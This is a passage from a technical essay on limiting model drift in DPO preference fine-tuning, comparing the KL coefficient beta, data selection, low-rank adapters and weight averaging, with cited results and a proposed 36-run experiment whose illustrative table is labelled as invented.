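In Song and colleagues' experiment, an explicit KL penalty reduced drift and improved the summaries. The penalty also applies to responses that appear in no preference pair. It needs prompts but no labels, so a developer could add coding or medical prompts to limit drift in those areas. In reinforcement learning, though, the penalty did not explain why models forgot less than they did under SFT.

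Staying very close to the reference can make a model lose more of its safety in later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains models so that their safety survives further fine-tuning. Within a limited range of KL, the models that had moved further from the reference kept more of their safety afterwards. The method searches for a policy whose nearby policies also score well, and a high β limits that search by keeping the policy close to the reference. The result may not hold for ordinary DPO, which doesn't aim to find such a policy.

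### Setting β by the gap between responses

β can also vary with the data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set it for each batch according to the batch's average implicit reward margin:

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average margin − M₀)]

Here M₀ is a running average of the margin and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1, a batch with an average margin of 2 gets β = 0.15, and a batch with an average margin of 0 gets β = 0.05. For a pair whose chosen response wins 90% of comparisons, the target shift is 14.6 nats in the first batch and 43.9 nats in the second.

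The rule came from an experiment with Pythia models. Training on the human-labelled pairs in HH-RLHF, which Wu and colleagues call "low gap", worked best at a low β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. They also made "high gap" pairs by replacing each rejected response with one from a small Pythia model, and a higher β helped on these pairs. The rejected responses in the two sets also come from different sources, so part of the effect could come from style rather than the gap.

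They then mixed the two sets in different proportions.

| Share of high-gap pairs | Plain DPO | β set per batch | β set per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 34.9% | 16.8% |

The adjustment improved the win rate, but changing the mix affected it far more. The full method also discards a fifth of each batch and tends to keep pairs with typical margins, so it is partly a form of data selection.

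Lee and colleagues set β for each pair, in roughly the opposite direction to Wu and colleagues' rule. Their method estimates whether a slightly lower or higher β would separate the two responses better, and it tends to raise β on pairs with small margins. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.3% for plain DPO. They also trained Gemma-2-2B at four values of β and plotted win rate against KL. Methods that periodically update the reference model reached higher KL than plain DPO, and had lower win rates than Lee and colleagues' method at the same KL. Wu and colleagues mainly report win rates, so it is unclear whether their rule reduces drift.

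The difference between the two rules matters for preservation because near-ties are less effective at keeping a model near its starting point when β is low. A rule that lowers β on near-ties therefore makes them less useful for limiting drift.

### Shorter runs, adapters and averaged weights

Training on fewer pairs is a simple way to shorten a run. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 43,835 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. The model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics fell by 5.4 points. Training on a random 5% of the pairs reduced the drop to 2.1 points and kept 84% of the gain in preference accuracy. At three passes and a batch size of 128, the full run takes about 1,027 steps and the 5% run about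 51.

Training in the full run was probably harsher than usual. Its learning rate was five to ten times those Yuan and colleagues tried for models of similar size, and they made only one pass over their data. A smaller learning rate might have prevented much of the loss without any data selection. Stopping early has a similar effect, and at low β it often also improves the policy.

Low-rank adapters add the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change to the weights can still be large, and even a small change in certain directions can alter the model's behaviour on all inputs. Both the damage to Yuan's router task and the persona drift under SFT occurred with adapters. Adapters save memory, but they don't reliably preserve the original model's behaviour.

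Weight averaging controls drift after training. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was adapted to Wolof with SFT and then trained with DPO on 233,804 pairs, none of them in Wolof. The best average weighted the original, SFT and DPO models equally. If the DPO model equals the SFT model plus a preference update, this average keeps two thirds of the SFT update and one third of the preference update.

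In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged pretrained models with their post-trained versions to see what this restored. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The table gives two results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Benchmark | Pretrained accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Blend accuracy | Calibration error, post-trained → blend |
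|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, 90% post-trained | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 → 0.074 |
| GPQA, 70% post-trained | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 → 0.065 |

The blends recovered most of the lost calibration and were at least as accurate as either parent, but toxicity rose as they moved closer to the pretrained model. A developer who wants to preserve an instruction-tuned reference should average with that reference instead, so that both parents have its safety training.

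Averaging a trained model's weights with those of its starting point shrinks the update, and a developer can try many blends without training again. For small updates, halving the weight change roughly halves each shift in log-probability and cuts KL to about a quarter. However, averaging scales the whole update, so it can't separate a wanted change from an unwanted one.

### The case for using data

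The coefficient β sets how far the policy moves, while the preference pairs determine the direction. In the reweighting formula for DPO, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 at β = 0.1 and a factor of 4 at β = 0.5. This remains a gain at any positive β, but reversing the labels turns it into a loss, as the sycophancy results for the Olmo 3 pairs showed.

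Choosing the data can also limit drift in ways that a single global penalty can't. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by several properties, divided them into fifths and trained on each fifth at the same β. One property was the *reference margin*, the difference between the reference model's average log-probability per token for the chosen and the rejected response. Forgetting was 0.08 points on the fifth with the lowest risk score, where this margin was small, and 3.48 points on the fifth with the highest. The model also learned the preference least well from the highest-risk fifth. In another case, keeping only pairs with low CHES scores raised refusals more than adding an SFT term did.

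The third argument is that data can favour solutions close to the starting model. A small reference margin means the two responses are about equally typical of the reference model. Shao and colleagues found this for responses the model writes itself. In the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, training on labels chosen to be closest to the starting network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

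Kim and colleagues combined the reference margin, the difference in length, and the overlap in vocabulary with general benchmarks into one risk score. They then compared ways of choosing 5% of the pairs. Each cell gives the points lost on the general benchmarks, followed by the points gained in preference accuracy.

| Model and preference | All pairs | Random 5% | Selective DPO's 5% | Lowest-risk 5% |
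|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 | 5.2 / 5.6 | 0.9 / 4.6 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 5.4 / 10.5 | 0.9 / 10.8 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 3.4 | 0.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.5 / 8.1 | 0.7 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 8.9 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

The last three columns have the same β and the same numbers of pairs and steps, but their losses differ by a factor of up to 26. Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs that are easiest to learn, caused about as much forgetting with 5% of the helpfulness pairs as training on all of them did. The lowest-risk selection also kept its advantage over the other selections at five values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, so that advantage did not come only from a better-tuned β.

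This is the best evidence for data as a control, but it is limited. Kim and colleagues tuned the risk score on held-out questions from the same benchmarks and did not report KL or repeated seeds. One benchmark has only 164 questions, so differences of less than a point mean little. The gain is also measured by the share of test pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, which is weak evidence about the responses it writes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relation between a similar accuracy measure and win rates under DPO.

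### The case against using data

β is one number, and it can often do the same job. In the Chinese–English translation test, adding ties at β = 0.1 and raising β to 0.5 without ties both brought KL to about 51 nats, with similar scores. The higher β needed half as many pairs. Anyone who wants only less movement in the same direction should probably try it first.

Ties also waste labels in plain DPO, because each pair has to be produced and judged, but the resulting updates largely cancel. Tie-aware losses made better use of the same pairs in two of three tasks, but using them changes the loss as well as the data.

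The most serious objection is that selection changes several properties of the data at once. When Gao, Li and colleagues kept the easiest pairs for Selective DPO, they also removed many mathematics questions. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs into fifths by length difference, and forgetting ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points across the fifths. A selection that happens to even out lengths could therefore limit forgetting for that reason alone. The developer may then attribute the result to the wrong property and find that the selection rule fails on the next dataset.

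### A test with 36 runs

To compare how the data mix and β affect drift in a particular model, a developer could train on four mixes at three values of β with three seeds each, for a total of 36 runs. The mixes might be the original pairs, a version with some clear pairs replaced by near-ties, a version with the highest-risk pairs replaced, and a version in which the reference model wrote both responses. Values of β such as 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 are far enough apart for the KL ranges of the different mixes to overlap.

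The invented numbers below show why single runs mislead. Each cell gives KL in nats, then task gain in points, averaged over seeds.

| Mix (invented results) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 5 / 5 | 16 / 8 | 40 / 9 |
| With near-ties | 2 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 16 / 8 |
| Reference model's own pairs | 8 / 8 | 20 / 10 | 45 / 11 |

The full curves show that a model trained on the original pairs or on the mix with near-ties drifts 16 nats to gain 8 points, while one trained on its own pairs drifts only 8 nats. The near-ties therefore did nothing that a higher β couldn't do. A developer who tested only β = 0.1 would instead conclude that near-ties cut drift by two thirds and that the model's own pairs increase it.

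The full procedure would be:

1. Fix the task measure, the KL prompts, and the tests of capability and character before training.
2. Save several checkpoints in every run. They show what early stopping achieves without further training, and blends of the final weights with the reference do the same for averaging.
3. Plot task gain against KL for each mix, with every seed visible. Measure KL on fresh samples, using the same prompts for all runs.
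4. Choose the gain the product needs, and find the checkpoint or blend from each mix that comes closest to it. Discard a mix that never reaches it.
5. Compare capability and character among those models. If a mix does no better than the original pairs with a different β, use β.

The last comparison is necessary because Chen, Razin and colleagues found that KL is only a rough guide to damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially. They also advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. If the developer adds ORPO or reinforcement learning to the test, they should judge the methods by the capability and character results.

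Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the difference between two mixes at one β. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as in Yuan's extraction task, the 90% interval for that difference is about ±4.0 points. If the difference is similar at every β, pooling all nine runs per mix narrows the interval to about ±1.9 points.

The mixes also have to match in everything except the property under test.

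| Hold fixed | Why it matters | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen responses | Better ones raise scores even when the gap stays constant | Use the same spread of ratings in each mix |
| Response length | A difference in length can create a margin by itself | Match average lengths and the chosen-minus-rejected difference |
| Number of pairs | More comparisons support a larger KL budget, by the rule of Aouad and colleagues | Replace pairs instead of adding or deleting them |
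| Optimizer steps | A random 5% of the pairs forgot much less than all of them | Use the same batch size, passes and learning-rate schedule |
| Prompt coverage | A mix without mathematics may harm mathematics | Use the same prompts, or the same share of each task |

A difference in length can widen the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses even when the policy has learned nothing about which is better. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05 nats, and the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, the gap widens by 5 nats.

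Replacing clear pairs with near-ties keeps the number of pairs fixed but leaves fewer clear pairs to learn from. A developer with spare near-ties may prefer to know the effect of adding them, and should compare that mix with one that adds the same number of ordinary pairs. If each run takes about 40 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, as training on UltraFeedback did for Pang and colleagues, the 36 runs would take about a day, not counting the evaluations.
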